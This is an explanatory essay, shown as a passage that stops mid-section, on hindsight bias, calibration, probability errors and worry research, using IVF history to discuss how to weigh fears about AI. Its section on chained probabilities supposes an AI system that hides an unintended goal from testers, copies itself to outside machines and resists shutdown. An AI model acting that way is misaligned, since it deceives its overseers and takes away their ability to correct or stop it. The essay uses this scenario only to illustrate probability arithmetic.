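# Why Fears of New Technology Often Look Exaggerated in Hindsight, How Worry Persuades the Worrier, and How to Calibrate Concern about AI

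## Judging a fear before and after the outcome

Many new technologies have met predictions of harm that later generations found exaggerated. Some explanations focus on how a possible danger came to feel probable to the people who worried, and others on how knowing the outcome affects the people who judge them later. A *foresight judgement* is an estimate of a risk before the outcome is known, and a *hindsight judgement* is an assessment of an earlier fear or decision once the outcome is known. The difference matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because people who want to calm fears of AI often point to past fears that did not come true.

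A familiar case is the alarm over "test-tube babies", conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Egg and sperm are joined in a laboratory, and a doctor then places the embryo in the womb. While the physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe were developing IVF in Britain, critics feared that it would cause birth defects. *A Baby Named Louise* (Long, 2026) recounts that in 1971 the Medical Research Council, Britain's public funder of medical science, rejected a grant application after its reviewers raised that concern. The geneticist James Watson predicted "a lot of mistakes", and the bioethicist Leon Kass asserted that IVF would cause deformity. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in July 1978, and doctors ran more than 60 tests on her within days. The newspaper group that bought the story had agreed to pay the full fee only if she had no serious malformation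 or mental disability.

The critics had thalidomide in mind. The drug, prescribed for morning sickness, had caused birth defects, and *Looking into the Test Tube*, a history of IVF on British television, points out that the scandal was only a generation old.

The same fear looks very different now. *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* (Lyne, 2025) reports an estimate of 13 to 17 million IVF babies by 2024, and in Australia IVF accounts for one birth in 16. The critics were not wholly wrong, though. *Congenital anomalies observed in children conceived through assisted reproductive technology* (Bhat, Dhyani and colleagues, 2025) pooled 70 studies and found anomalies about 1.4 times as common after assisted reproduction as after natural conception. Results varied considerably between studies, and the gap tends to shrink once researchers adjust for the parents' age, health and infertility.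 If the ordinary risk were 3 in 100 (a figure for illustration), a ratio of 1.4 would raise it to about 4 in 100. That hardly fits the ordinary meaning of "a lot of mistakes", although the phrase gives no number.

People use cases like this one to support two claims. The first is that people overestimate the dangers of new technology when they judge it in advance. Feifer (2018), who spent years reading old prophecies of doom for the podcast *Pessimists Archive*, concedes that today's fears may prove justified but writes that the track record of technological fear-mongering "is not strong". Komninou (2026), in *We've Been Here Before*, applies the same idea to AI, citing past worries about writing, radio and the word processor, but grants that none of the people who worried was unreasonable. Scientific American contrasts the needless fears with real harms, citing thalidomide and the thousands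 of people killed each year by drivers distracted by their phones.

The second claim is that people who worry about a technology persuade themselves to worry more. They imagine ways it could go wrong, treat each one as a reason for concern, and become more convinced without learning anything new about the technology. This would be a form of *self-persuasion*, in which people change their beliefs because of reasons they came up with themselves.

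Either claim could be true without the other. A person can talk herself into a fear that happens to be accurate, and a whole country can overestimate a danger because it trusted one bad experiment.

### What "overestimate" can mean

The simplest kind of overestimate is a probability that is too high. If Watson expected one in three IVF babies to have a serious anomaly, we can show he was wrong by counting the anomalies among IVF births.

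A person can also get the probability right and the severity wrong. Long argues that many people in the late 1970s saw congenital anomalies as a disaster to avoid no matter what. A reader today might accept their estimate of how often anomalies would occur but think they misjudged how bad life with one would be. A fair estimate of severity may also become outdated from one decade to the next as medicine changes. For babies with myelomeningocele, a serious form of spina bifida, a British government note of 1964 put survival at 33 per cent before surgeons began to close the lesion soon after birth and at 50 to 70 per cent afterwards.

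Some disagreements that look like overestimates are about values. According to *Use of in vitro fertilization*, critics accused scientists of playing God as early as the 1930s, when the first animal experiments appeared, and repeated the charge with more fervour in 1978. Kass (1979), writing after Louise Brown's birth, recalled concluding in 1972 that "it would be foolish to acquire and use these powers". Thirteen million births do not refute that view, since someone who thinks it wrong to make babies in a laboratory can accept every figure in Lyne's report. A later reader would be wrong to count such an objection as a failed prediction. Separating objections from predictions takes some care, though, because the same critic often makes both. Kass also predicted deformity, which evidence can test.

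### Calibration

Even when people disagree only about probability, they need a standard for judging forecasts. The usual one is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events that a forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten.

Suppose a forecaster issues 20 warnings about 20 unrelated technologies and gives each a 10% chance of serious harm. Two of the harms occur, as many as she should have expected. Someone who reads her warnings forty years later and ignores the percentages will think the 18 that didn't come true were foolish. The two that did may not impress him much either, because of *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was.

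He should judge her by the probability she stated. If she had given each danger a 50% chance, she should have expected about ten harms, and the odds of seeing two or fewer would have been around 1 in 5,000. The same 18 non-events would then be strong evidence that she had overestimated. Most old warnings are hard to score because they don't include a percentage, and a phrase like "a lot of mistakes" could mean 5% or 50%.

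Small records are also noisy. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 20 independent warnings, each at 10%, will see none of them come true about 12% of the time. A single case is even weaker evidence. If IVF had carried a 30% risk of serious anomaly, which would have been a medical scandal, the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, would still have had a 70% chance of being healthy. Brown wrote that it is hard to tell what would have happened to IVF if she had been born with any disability. The public treated her health as much stronger evidence about IVF than a single birth could provide.

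Some well-calibrated forecasters are more useful than others. The woman who gave all 20 technologies the same 10% was well calibrated, but someone who could have picked out the two dangerous ones in advance would have been more useful and also well calibrated.

### False alarms, misses and harms that a warning prevents

Warnings and outcomes can combine in four ways.

| | Harm occurs | No harm occurs |
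|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | The warning was right; if people ignored it, the case is a miss | A false alarm, or a harm that precautions prevented |
| **No warning** | A miss | Silence was right |

A *false alarm*, in the strict sense, is a warning about a harm that would not have occurred even without precautions. A *miss* is a real harm that nobody warned about, or that happened after people ignored a warning.

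When a warning leads people to prevent the harm, the case looks just like a false alarm from outside. This is called the *preparedness paradox*. To tell the two apart, we need to know what would have happened if people had ignored the warning, and there is usually no comparable case in which they did.

IVF clinics used to transfer several embryos at once to raise the chance of pregnancy, and multiple births, which are riskier for mother and baby, were very common. Better freezing let clinics transfer one embryo and keep the others for later. Lyne reports that more than 93% of Australian cycles now use a single embryo and that fewer than 3% of births are multiple. This change in practice removed most of the problem, so a reader who knew only today's figures might wrongly think that concern about multiple births had been exaggerated.

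The precaution against anomalies in 1978 is harder to classify. Before Edwards and Steptoe would implant an embryo, the Browns had to sign a document allowing Steptoe to test the fetus by amniocentesis, which samples the fluid around it, and to end the pregnancy if he found any abnormality. Such screening could keep a chromosomal disorder out of the birth statistics without making IVF less likely to cause one. Louise Brown's good health was therefore weaker evidence of IVF's safety than it seemed.

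### When precaution pays

Weather forecasters have a standard way to work out how probable a harm must be before people should act on it, and Roulston and Smith (2004) apply it to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. If the villagers run to the hillside, they lose work worth C whether or not there is a wolf. If they stay at home, they lose sheep worth L, but only if there is a wolf. When the probability of a wolf is p, staying at home costs pL on average, so the boy should cry out whenever p is greater than C/L. Roulston and Smith value an hour of six villagers' time at $60 and three sheep at $600, which puts the threshold at 10%.

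A boy who followed this rule could be "wrong" up to nine times in ten. The villagers in the fable stopped listening after two or three alarms without a wolf, which suggests to Roulston and Smith that the villagers had never weighed the effort of responding against the loss of the flock. They add that even perfect probability forecasts would produce "false" alarms, meaning warnings that no event follows. That definition causes no problem for weather, because a warning doesn't stop a storm, but for technology it would also count warnings that prevented the harm.

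The fable assumes that running to the hillside saves every sheep. Most precautions do less, so the rule needs one more term, r, for the share of the harm that the precaution prevents. Without the precaution the expected loss is pL. With it, people pay C and still face an expected loss of p(1 − r)L. Precaution is the cheaper course when

p × r × L > C.

Suppose a harm has a 5% chance of occurring and would cause a loss of 100, and a precaution that costs 2 would halve that loss. The precaution prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5, which is more than it costs, so taking it is right. Over a hundred such decisions, the harm occurs about five times. People who never take the precaution lose about 500. People who always take it spend 200 and lose about 250 to the harm, for a total of about 450, even though about 95 of their precautions look wasted.

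An overestimate changes the decision only if it crosses the break-even probability, which is C/(rL), or 4% in this example. If the true chance was 3% and anxiety raised the estimate to 5%, the overestimate led to the wrong decision. With a loss of 1,000, the break-even probability falls to 0.4%, and the same overestimate would have changed nothing. Whether exaggeration counts against a decision therefore depends on the stakes. The rule treats a loss of 100 as exactly a hundred times as bad as a loss of 1, so people who especially want to avoid ruin may reasonably act at lower probabilities than it gives.

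C is easy to underestimate because it includes the good the technology would have done in the meantime. Edwards had met obstacles before the Medical Research Council's refusal in 1971. *Robert Edwards*, a biographical article, describes how the director of the National Institute for Medical Research had banned work on human IVF there by the time Edwards left in 1962. Nobody can say how much sooner IVF would have arrived with official support, but some couples grew too old to benefit while they waited. Komninou similarly argues that when organisations restrict AI tools, people overlook the harms of caution because they are slower and less noticeable than the risks.

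Public warnings raise a further difficulty, because listeners lose patience with false alarms. Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that a smaller share of people comply as false alarms become more common. In their simplest version, the share who comply equals the probability at which the forecaster starts to warn, forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and protection costs very little compared with the loss. The best threshold for warning is then about 58%, far above the ratio of cost to loss. The UK Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. So a forecaster may have good reason not to warn of a danger even when each listener would be right to act if they knew the odds. Roulston and Smith suggest publishing the probability and leaving the decision to the people who bear the costs.

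### Base rates and reference classes

All of this takes p as given, but a new technology has no record from which to estimate p. The usual substitute is a *base rate*, which is how often something happens in a set of comparable past cases, called the *reference class*. The choice of reference class can decide the answer. A reviewer in 1971 could have grouped IVF with medical interventions in early pregnancy, including thalidomide. Or he could have grouped it with feared inventions in general, including the early railways, whose speeds of up to 30 kilometres an hour people blamed for "railway sickness". Suppose, for illustration, that 2 in 10 of the first group had done serious harm and 2 in 100 of the second. The reviewer's starting estimate would be 20% or 2%, and with the break-even point of 4% from the example above, he would take the precaution in the first case and skip it in the second.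 IVF belongs to both groups, and arithmetic cannot determine which to use. But one can check whether the class was chosen with the outcome already known. Feifer's reading covered dozens of innovations "now taken for granted", a criterion that excludes thalidomide.

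## How imagining and explaining a danger makes it seem more likely

Someone who has no clear reference class for a new technology will often estimate its danger by imagining how it could go wrong. Imagining this can itself raise the estimate. In psychology experiments since the 1970s, people asked to picture or explain an event have usually come to think it more likely, even though they were given no new evidence about it.

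### Imagining an outcome

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students who imagined Carter winning then rated a Carter victory more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champions. Those who imagined a good season more often predicted that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they expected.

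Carroll asked some students to explain the event as well as imagine it, and explaining it made no difference. This complicates the idea of self-persuasion, because imagining the event was enough to make it seem more likely, even without reasons. Carroll attributed the effect to the *availability heuristic*, judging how likely something is by how easily examples or reasons come to mind. A student who has already pictured Carter's victory can picture it again more easily, and she takes that ease as a sign that the victory is likely.

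Imagining an outcome can change a forecast without making it less accurate. Carter won, so the students who had imagined his victory were closer to the truth.

Carroll's students were predicting public events, whereas Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) asked people to imagine things happening to themselves. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, a reprint of a 1985 study) summarises the results. People who imagined winning a contest or being under arrest for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe when a company offered it to them. The subscriptions are weaker evidence about perceived likelihood than the arrest result, because picturing an enjoyable evening of television could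 simply make people want it more, while few people want to be arrested.

In the 1985 study, imagining a disease that was easy to picture made people think they were more likely to catch it, but trying to imagine one that was hard to picture made it seem less likely. Schwarz (2023) describes a similar effect with heart disease. A person who struggles to list eight things he does that raise his risk may conclude that he does little that is dangerous, even if he manages to list all eight.

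Trying to think of dangers does not always increase fear. Someone who tries to work out how a new technology could kill people, and finds it hard, may end up calmer than before. That calm would be no better founded than the alarm of someone who found it easy, because both estimates depend on how easily each person happened to imagine a danger.

### Treating a danger as true for a moment

Explaining an event, like picturing it, tends to make it seem more likely, an effect that Hirt and Markman (1995) call robust in *Multiple Explanation*. They describe an early experiment in which Ross and colleagues (1977) gave people detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. Although the readers knew the event was hypothetical, they judged it more likely after explaining it. Other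 researchers found the same effect for elections, sport and people's own performance on a word puzzle. In one study, people were still more confident a week later in a theory they had explained.

In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), the psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed such experiments and proposed a cause beyond availability. He argued that people who explain or imagine something temporarily assume that it is true and then ask how well it accounts for what they know. This assumption changes how they frame the problem, weigh the evidence and look for further information.

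Suppose a reviewer in 1971 wonders whether IVF will cause birth defects. To think it through, he assumes that it will and asks how. He now compares the evidence with that possibility and gives little attention to others. Thalidomide seems highly relevant. A litter of healthy laboratory animals looks like luck, or like proof that animals differ from people. If he goes to the library, he looks for cases of damaged embryos. After an hour he correctly concludes that the hypothesis fits the evidence well, and he drops the assumption. But he keeps the confidence it gave him, and he has never asked how well the same evidence fits the hypothesis that IVF is safe.

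If Koehler is right, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true should raise their confidence in it, even if they produce no reasons. That would explain why imagining the election was enough to influence Carroll's students. It also suggests that having people explain another outcome as well could reduce the bias. When Hirt and Markman had some participants explain two different outcomes of the same event, the bias shrank. The second outcome did not have to be the opposite of the first, but the effect depended on how plausible people found it. After explaining one alternative, participants thought of others that nobody had mentioned.

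A person who works out how a danger could come about may discover a mechanism she hadn't known of, and should then consider the danger more likely. But in the case-history experiment, the researchers chose which event each reader would explain, and nothing in the patient's history suggested that their choice was significant. The same history could make suicide seem more likely to one reader and a gift to the Peace Corps seem more likely to another. Discovering a real mechanism does show people that the harm is possible, but its probability also depends on everything that could happen instead.

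### Why a detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one

An imagined danger is usually a story with a cause and an effect, and the details that make it convincing also make it less probable. The probability that A and B both happen cannot exceed the probability that A happens, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. People who rate the combination as more likely than A commit the *conjunction fallacy*.

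Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested professional forecasters for it. In July 1982 they approached 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts from industry, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second event includes the first and demands an invasion on top, so it has to be less likely or at most equally likely. The first group's average was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%, more than three times as high. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

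Students made the same error about disasters. One group put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, and another put the chance of an earthquake in California followed by such a flood at 3.1%.

A causal link between the parts of the story seems to matter. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a man chosen at random was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, 58% chose the second. They then changed the question so that one man had the heart attack and an unrelated man was over 55. The combination still could not be more likely than the heart attack alone, but now only 29% chose it.

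Critics have argued that people misread the question in many of these problems. Asked to compare "a bank teller" with "a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement", a reader may take the first phrase to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. That can't have happened in Istanbul, since each forecaster saw only one version. But a forecaster might have estimated how likely a suspension would be if Russia did invade. Tversky and Kahneman agree that this question comes more naturally, and they think its higher answer raises people's estimates without their noticing. Still, 0.47% would be strangely low as a literal answer to that question.

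They also ran a version in which people bet on sequences of coloured dice rolls, with no mention of probability. One sequence was another sequence with an extra roll added at the front, so it could not be the better bet. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer one. Both experts and laypeople have made the error, in several kinds of problem. It becomes much rarer when the question asks how many people out of a group fit each description, so Yudkowsky (2006) is too confident when he writes, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, that the error has survived every test meant to explain it away.

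A small shift in an estimate can change a decision. In the earlier example, a precaution that costs 2 and halves a loss of 1,000 was worth taking if the probability of the loss was above 0.4%. A planner who used the average estimates from Istanbul would take the precaution after reading about the invasion, but not after reading about the suspension alone.

The two averages cannot both be right, but the experiment does not show which was wrong. The story of an invasion may have made a remote event seem too likely, or the first group may have set its estimate too low because its members had not thought of anything that would make the two governments break off relations.

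### The arithmetic of a chain

Most stories about technological disaster have more than two steps. Suppose someone describes how an AI system could cause a catastrophe. The system acquires a goal that its makers did not intend, conceals the goal during testing, gains access to important computer networks, copies itself to machines its makers don't control, and then withstands every attempt to shut it down. Suppose too that each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened. (The figure is for illustration.) The probability of the whole story is

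0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33.

Suppose a story has five steps, each 80% likely if the previous ones happen. The probability of the story falls to about 51% after three steps and 33% after all five. A reader who takes it one step at a time doesn't see these figures, because she only judges that each event would probably follow from the last. If she concludes that the whole story is about 80% likely, she has overestimated its probability by a factor of almost two and a half. Yudkowsky describes the same tendency with seven events that are each 90% likely. People overestimate the chance that all seven will happen, which is 48% if the events are independent.

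Multiplying can also make a story look less likely than it is. The 33% is correct only if each 80% is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. If someone instead estimates each step's overall chance at 80% and multiplies, the answer may be much too low, because the steps may tend to happen together. For example, a system able to conceal a goal from its testers would probably also be good at getting into computer networks. If all five steps always occurred together or not at all, the whole story would be 80% likely. A sceptic can make any danger look negligible in the same way, by dividing the story into twenty small steps and giving each of them 80%. The total is then about 1%, even if some of those steps were nearly certain once the others had happened.

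### Listing the ways a harm could happen

A story adds conditions to an event, but people can also describe an event in more detail without adding conditions, by listing the ways it could happen. "Death in an accident" and "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" describe the same event, so they must have the same probability. But people tend to judge the second more likely.

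Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, where ordinary probability theory attaches them to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person at that moment. When someone weighs a hypothesis A against an alternative B, the judged probability is

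P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. Suppose the statement "this technology will do serious harm" has a support of 1 for some reader and "it will not" has a support of 4. She judges the probability of harm to be 1/5, or 20%. Then somebody lists three kinds of harm that the technology might do. Each brings some evidence to mind, and their support comes to 2 in total. Her estimate rises to 2/6, or 33%, although the list describes nothing that "serious harm" did not already cover. If she then listed the ways in which the technology might turn out to be harmless, and the support for that side also doubled, she would be back at 20%.

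The formula also predicts when judged probabilities will add up to more than 100%. With only two possibilities, the judgements P(A, B) and P(B, A) always add up to 100%. Suppose instead that there are three possibilities, each with a support of 2 when named, and that any two of them have a support of only 3 when lumped together as "something else". A person who judges each possibility in turn gives it 2/(2 + 3), or 40%, so the three add up to 120%.

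Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this pattern among doctors. They described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of one randomly assigned outcome.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
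| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| **Total** | **164%** |

The same researchers gave the case to medical students, asking half for the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay and half for the chance that he would die there. The two groups' estimates added up to 99%, so simply being asked about an outcome had not inflated them. The inflation arose when a doctor compared one named outcome with several unnamed ones. In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported a similar effect among political experts, whose probabilities added up to more than 100% when they worked through scenarios for the future.

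The doctors in Tel Aviv might have assumed that nobody would ask about an outcome unless it was fairly likely. Redelmeier and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because the doctors knew their peers were judging different outcomes, and because the effect also appeared in experiments where people knew the question was chosen at random.

The medical case helps answer the question that the Istanbul experiment left open, because published records show how often patients like this one die or survive. All four groups of doctors gave estimates above the recorded frequencies, including the group that judged the best outcome, survival for more than ten years. In this case, then, naming an outcome led to overestimates whether the outcome was good or bad. A person who asks only how a technology might turn out well should be just as prone to the error as one who asks only how it might do harm.

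Listing possibilities can also correct an estimate. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 59 hospital doctors to diagnose a young woman with abdominal pain. One group gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", which got 50% on average. The other group's list included three more diagnoses, one of them appendicitis, and they gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. They put gastroenteritis at 16%, compared with 31% in the first group. The longer list had reminded them of illnesses they might have overlooked, or at least made them take those illnesses more seriously. Nobody knew the right diagnosis, but a doctor who has not thought of appendicitis will have trouble estimating the chance of gastroenteritis accurately.

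*The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022) reviews other researchers' findings that listing causes raises the judged likelihood of product failures, audit outcomes and trial verdicts. But listing only a few of the possible causes has sometimes lowered the estimate, apparently because it drew attention away from the rest. Karmarkar and Kupor found another exception in their own experiments, most of which they preregistered, meaning they publicly fixed their plans beforehand. They told 390 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some participants saw only that figure, some also saw a list of seven kinds of flea that carried the infection, and some saw the list with a probability beside each flea, such as 8%. The people who saw the separate probabilities thought infection less likely, although the 58% total was on the same page. They seem to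 have come closer to averaging the small numbers than to adding them.

A list of ways AI could cause a disaster might therefore raise or lower a reader's fear, depending on whether the author puts a number beside each item.

### Several routes to the same harm

The arithmetic of chains is the usual reason for distrusting an elaborate prediction of disaster, but it applies to one story at a time. A harm can come about in more than one way. If two independent chains each have a 33% chance of ending in the same catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is

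1 − (0.67 × 0.67) = 0.55.

Someone who correctly judged each story to be unlikely would still be wrong to think the catastrophe unlikely. How much the second story adds to the total probability depends on how independent it is of the first. If the two share their first four steps and differ only in the fifth, the total rises only from 33% to 39%. AI catastrophe scenarios that begin with a system acquiring the wrong goal share at least that step, so a long list of them may contain fewer separate dangers than it seems to.

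People tend to overestimate the chance that a whole chain of events will happen, but underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will. Yudkowsky gives the example of seven events that each have a probability of 10%. People underestimate the chance that at least one of them will happen, which is 52% if the events are independent. He considers human extinction a harm of this kind, because any of several disasters could cause it, including one that nobody has foreseen. Tversky and Kahneman had already warned that when people judge probability by imagining scenarios, an outcome that needs a series of likely steps seems more likely than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. A person who has heard one gripping account of an AI catastrophe may therefore overestimate how likely that scenario is and still underestimate the total danger from AI.

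Reassurances can contain the same mistakes. Yudkowsky gives the example of somebody who dismisses a danger because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one of them would be enough for disaster. If each has an independent 80% chance of holding, the probability that all five hold is again 33%, so the protection has a two-in-three chance of failing. If instead any one of the five would be enough to prevent the harm, all five would have to fail for it to happen, and the chance of that is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3,000. The two arguments can sound exactly alike, so a listener has to ask whether safety depends on every reason holding or only one.

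## How worrying and arguing persuade the worrier

Worriers choose which danger to think about and have no set point at which to stop, unlike participants in a psychology experiment who are given an event to imagine or explain. In 1983 the psychologist Thomas Borkovec and colleagues defined worry as a chain of thoughts and images that is unpleasant and hard to control. *The Effect of Worrying on Intolerance of Uncertainty* quotes that definition and reports that roughly two thirds of people have at least one worry. About 2% have generalised anxiety disorder, in which worry is excessive and uncontrollable, at any one time. Much of the research on worry studies this small group or other heavy worriers, so it describes an extreme form of something most people do.

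### How a bout of worry keeps going

Suppose a father reads that a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous advice. His own daughter uses a chatbot for her homework, and he worries that it could do the same to her. He looks for ways this could happen and soon has several, since she trusts the chatbot and wouldn't tell him if it said something strange. He finds much less evidence against the danger, because the hundred evenings when she did her algebra and went to bed gave him nothing to remember. The danger now seems more likely than when he first read the story, which gives him a reason to think about it again, and he does so that night and the next. At the end of the week he warns the other parents at a school meeting, so he now has a public position to defend.

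Research on heavy worriers supports several parts of this loop. *The reasons why, once we start worrying, some of us just can't stop* (Jarrett, 2017) summarises a review by the psychologists Graham Davey and Frances Meeten. Problem worriers watch for threats and tend to read ambiguous situations as dangerous. For example, if a daughter hasn't been in touch today, they think she may be in trouble, when she may only be busy. This habit seems to help cause the worrying. Worriers who were trained to interpret ambiguous situations more positively, or to attend to their positive side, had fewer intrusive worries afterwards than a control group.

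Problem worriers also have trouble stopping. Many find worrying distressing but believe that it prevents bad things, and they feel they must go on until they have worked through every possibility. Less anxious people stop when they no longer feel like worrying. Problem worriers also use their mood to judge whether they have finished. If the father still feels uneasy at midnight, he concludes that he must have missed something, although his unease may come from two hours of thinking about chatbots.

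Worrying may even strengthen the motive to worry. *The Effect of Worrying on Intolerance of Uncertainty* reports an experiment in which people induced to worry became less tolerant of uncertainty. A person who cannot bear uncertainty will want to keep searching until he is sure, but no amount of thinking will make him sure that a new technology is harmless.

In *A catastrophizing assessment of worrisome thoughts* (1992), Vasey and Borkovec asked people to take two of their worries and say what bad thing might follow from each, then what might follow from that, and so on. Chronic worriers produced more steps than other people. They also grew more uncomfortable as they went along, even though each added step made the full sequence less probable. The other people's discomfort did not change.

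The length of a worrier's chain depends partly on their style of thinking, not only on how much they have to worry about or how long they have thought about the topic. Davey and Levy tested this in *Catastrophic worrying*, using a similar interview in six studies. Worriers produced longer chains than non-worriers even when given a hypothetical worry that was new to them, and also when they started from something good in their lives. They were also more likely to see the steps of the new worry as relevant to worries they already had, which would give them familiar reasons to fear an unfamiliar danger.

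### Reasons for and reasons against

Compared with other people, chronic worriers rate bad events in their own future as more likely. In *Worry is reasonable* (1991), MacLeod, Williams and Bekerian proposed that this is because of the reasons that come to mind. Worriers found it easier to explain why a bad event would happen and harder to explain why it would not. The researchers saw this as an ordinary case of the availability heuristic, with worriers judging probability as most people do, but from a lopsided set of reasons.

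The balance between reasons for and against worrying matters more than the number of reasons. Someone who can quickly think of six reasons why a chatbot might harm a child and six why it probably won't is well informed, and her estimate of the risk need not change.

It is less clear that the reasons cause the high estimates. Booth and Sharma (2021), in *Biased probability estimates in trait anxiety and trait depression*, asked 278 undergraduates to write down reasons why good and bad events might or might not happen to them, and then to rate how probable each event was. Students who were more anxious or depressed found it easier to think of reasons why bad things might happen, as the theory predicts, and they also rated bad events as more probable. But anxious students were still more pessimistic when Booth and Sharma controlled for how easily the reasons came to mind, so that ease did not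 explain their pessimism. Both the high estimates and the ready reasons could come from a third source, such as a general feeling of threat. Booth and Sharma warn that a different measure of availability might change the result, and they tested students with varying levels of anxiety, whereas MacLeod and colleagues were explaining chronic worry. Still, their finding is a serious problem for the view that worriers come to see bad events as probable by thinking of reasons for them.

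Another experiment suggests that a bout of worry can make a feared outcome seem worse without making it seem much more likely. In *Delineating the Role of Negative Verbal Thinking in Promoting Worry*, people thought about one of their worries in either a positive or a negative way, then rated the outcome they feared. Those who had thought negatively rated it as worse if it happened (8.26 on average, against 7.00) but hardly more likely (6.35 against 6.05, a difference that chance could easily explain). The rule for when a precaution is worth taking multiplies probability by loss, so if the father comes to see the harm as twice as bad, he will accept a precaution that is twice as burdensome, even if he thinks the harm is no more likely than before.

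Fearful people are more pessimistic about some things than others. *What's the Risk?* analysed questionnaires from about 630 people and found that a tendency to worry was the best predictor of expecting bad outcomes in general, but estimates of a particular outcome depended most on fear of that specific thing. Someone could therefore be calm about flying and cancer but still overestimate the danger of one particular technology.

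### What one-sided recall does to an estimate

If estimates do follow from the reasons people recall, a simple model shows how large the error could be. Suppose the father's probability that the chatbot will seriously harm his daughter should be 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. There are ten independent considerations he could take into account. Five of them each double the odds of harm and five each halve them, so together they change nothing:

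1/19 × 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1/19.

Now suppose he recalls only five of the ten, four that point to harm and one that points away from it. His odds become

1/19 × 2⁴ × 1/2 = 8/19,

which is a probability of 8/27, or about 30%. His neighbour, who works for a software company and would like chatbots to be safe, recalls one reason for harm and four against.

| Considerations recalled | Odds of harm | Probability |
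|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Four for, one against | 8 to 19 | 30% |
| One for, four against | 1 to 152 | 0.7% |

The two men now differ by a factor of about 45. Both made the mistake of treating five considerations as if they were all ten. Neither can find this mistake by going over his reasons again, because they are all true and he has weighed them correctly.

If the break-even point is 4%, the father is right to take the precaution, even though his estimate is exaggerated, and the neighbour is wrong to skip it. If it is 20%, the father is wrong instead.

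In principle, a person could correct for a one-sided memory. If the father knew that he recalls 80% of the reasons to expect harm and 20% of the reasons against, he could work out that recalling four reasons for and one against suggests there are five of each, which would bring him back to 5%. Hardly anyone knows such figures about himself, but he may well know that he spent an hour on one side and a minute on the other.

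Repetition could make the error much worse. If the father starts the next evening from 30% and counts the same five reasons again, he reaches 77%, and on the third evening he reaches 96%, though he has learned nothing since the first. Counting one fact twice under different names also inflates the estimate, but by less. If two of his four reasons for harm came from the same news story, he had only three, and his estimate should have been about 17%.

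Most worriers probably don't reach 96% in three evenings, and nobody worries by multiplying odds. The model's figure for the size of the error assumes that people update fully on whatever they recall and make no allowance for what they have left out. Experiments in which researchers assign people a side to argue come closer to measuring what actually happens.

### Arguing for a side

In 1954 the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King had students argue for a position that the researchers had picked. The speakers' private opinions tended to move towards that position, and moved more than those of students who only listened. Abraham Tesser's work on "mere thought", which he reviewed in 1978, found that people's attitudes could shift without their speaking to anyone. When people spent some time thinking about something they already liked or disliked, they tended to like or dislike it more.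 Tesser's participants were building on their own first reaction, while Janis and King's students were influenced by the role they had to play. The worried father is like Tesser's participants until the school meeting, and like Janis and King's speakers from then on.

In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied the question outside the laboratory, with 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers announce a motion, randomly assign teams to argue for or against it, and give them 15 minutes to prepare without research. The debaters know that the assignment is random, so it is no evidence of which side is right. Any new reasons they have come from themselves or their one teammate.

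Just before each debate, the researchers asked debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, one statement was that more than 35% of British people surveyed in 2018 thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Accurate answers improved a debater's chance of a cash prize. The two sides had given the same answers on average before they knew the motions or which side they would argue. After 15 minutes of preparation, their answers were 7 percentage points apart, with each side leaning towards the facts that would help its case. A gap of about 6 points also opened in their estimates of how likely their side was to win most of the debates in other rooms, which their own skill could not affect. But before the debate they showed little bias when dividing money between charities.

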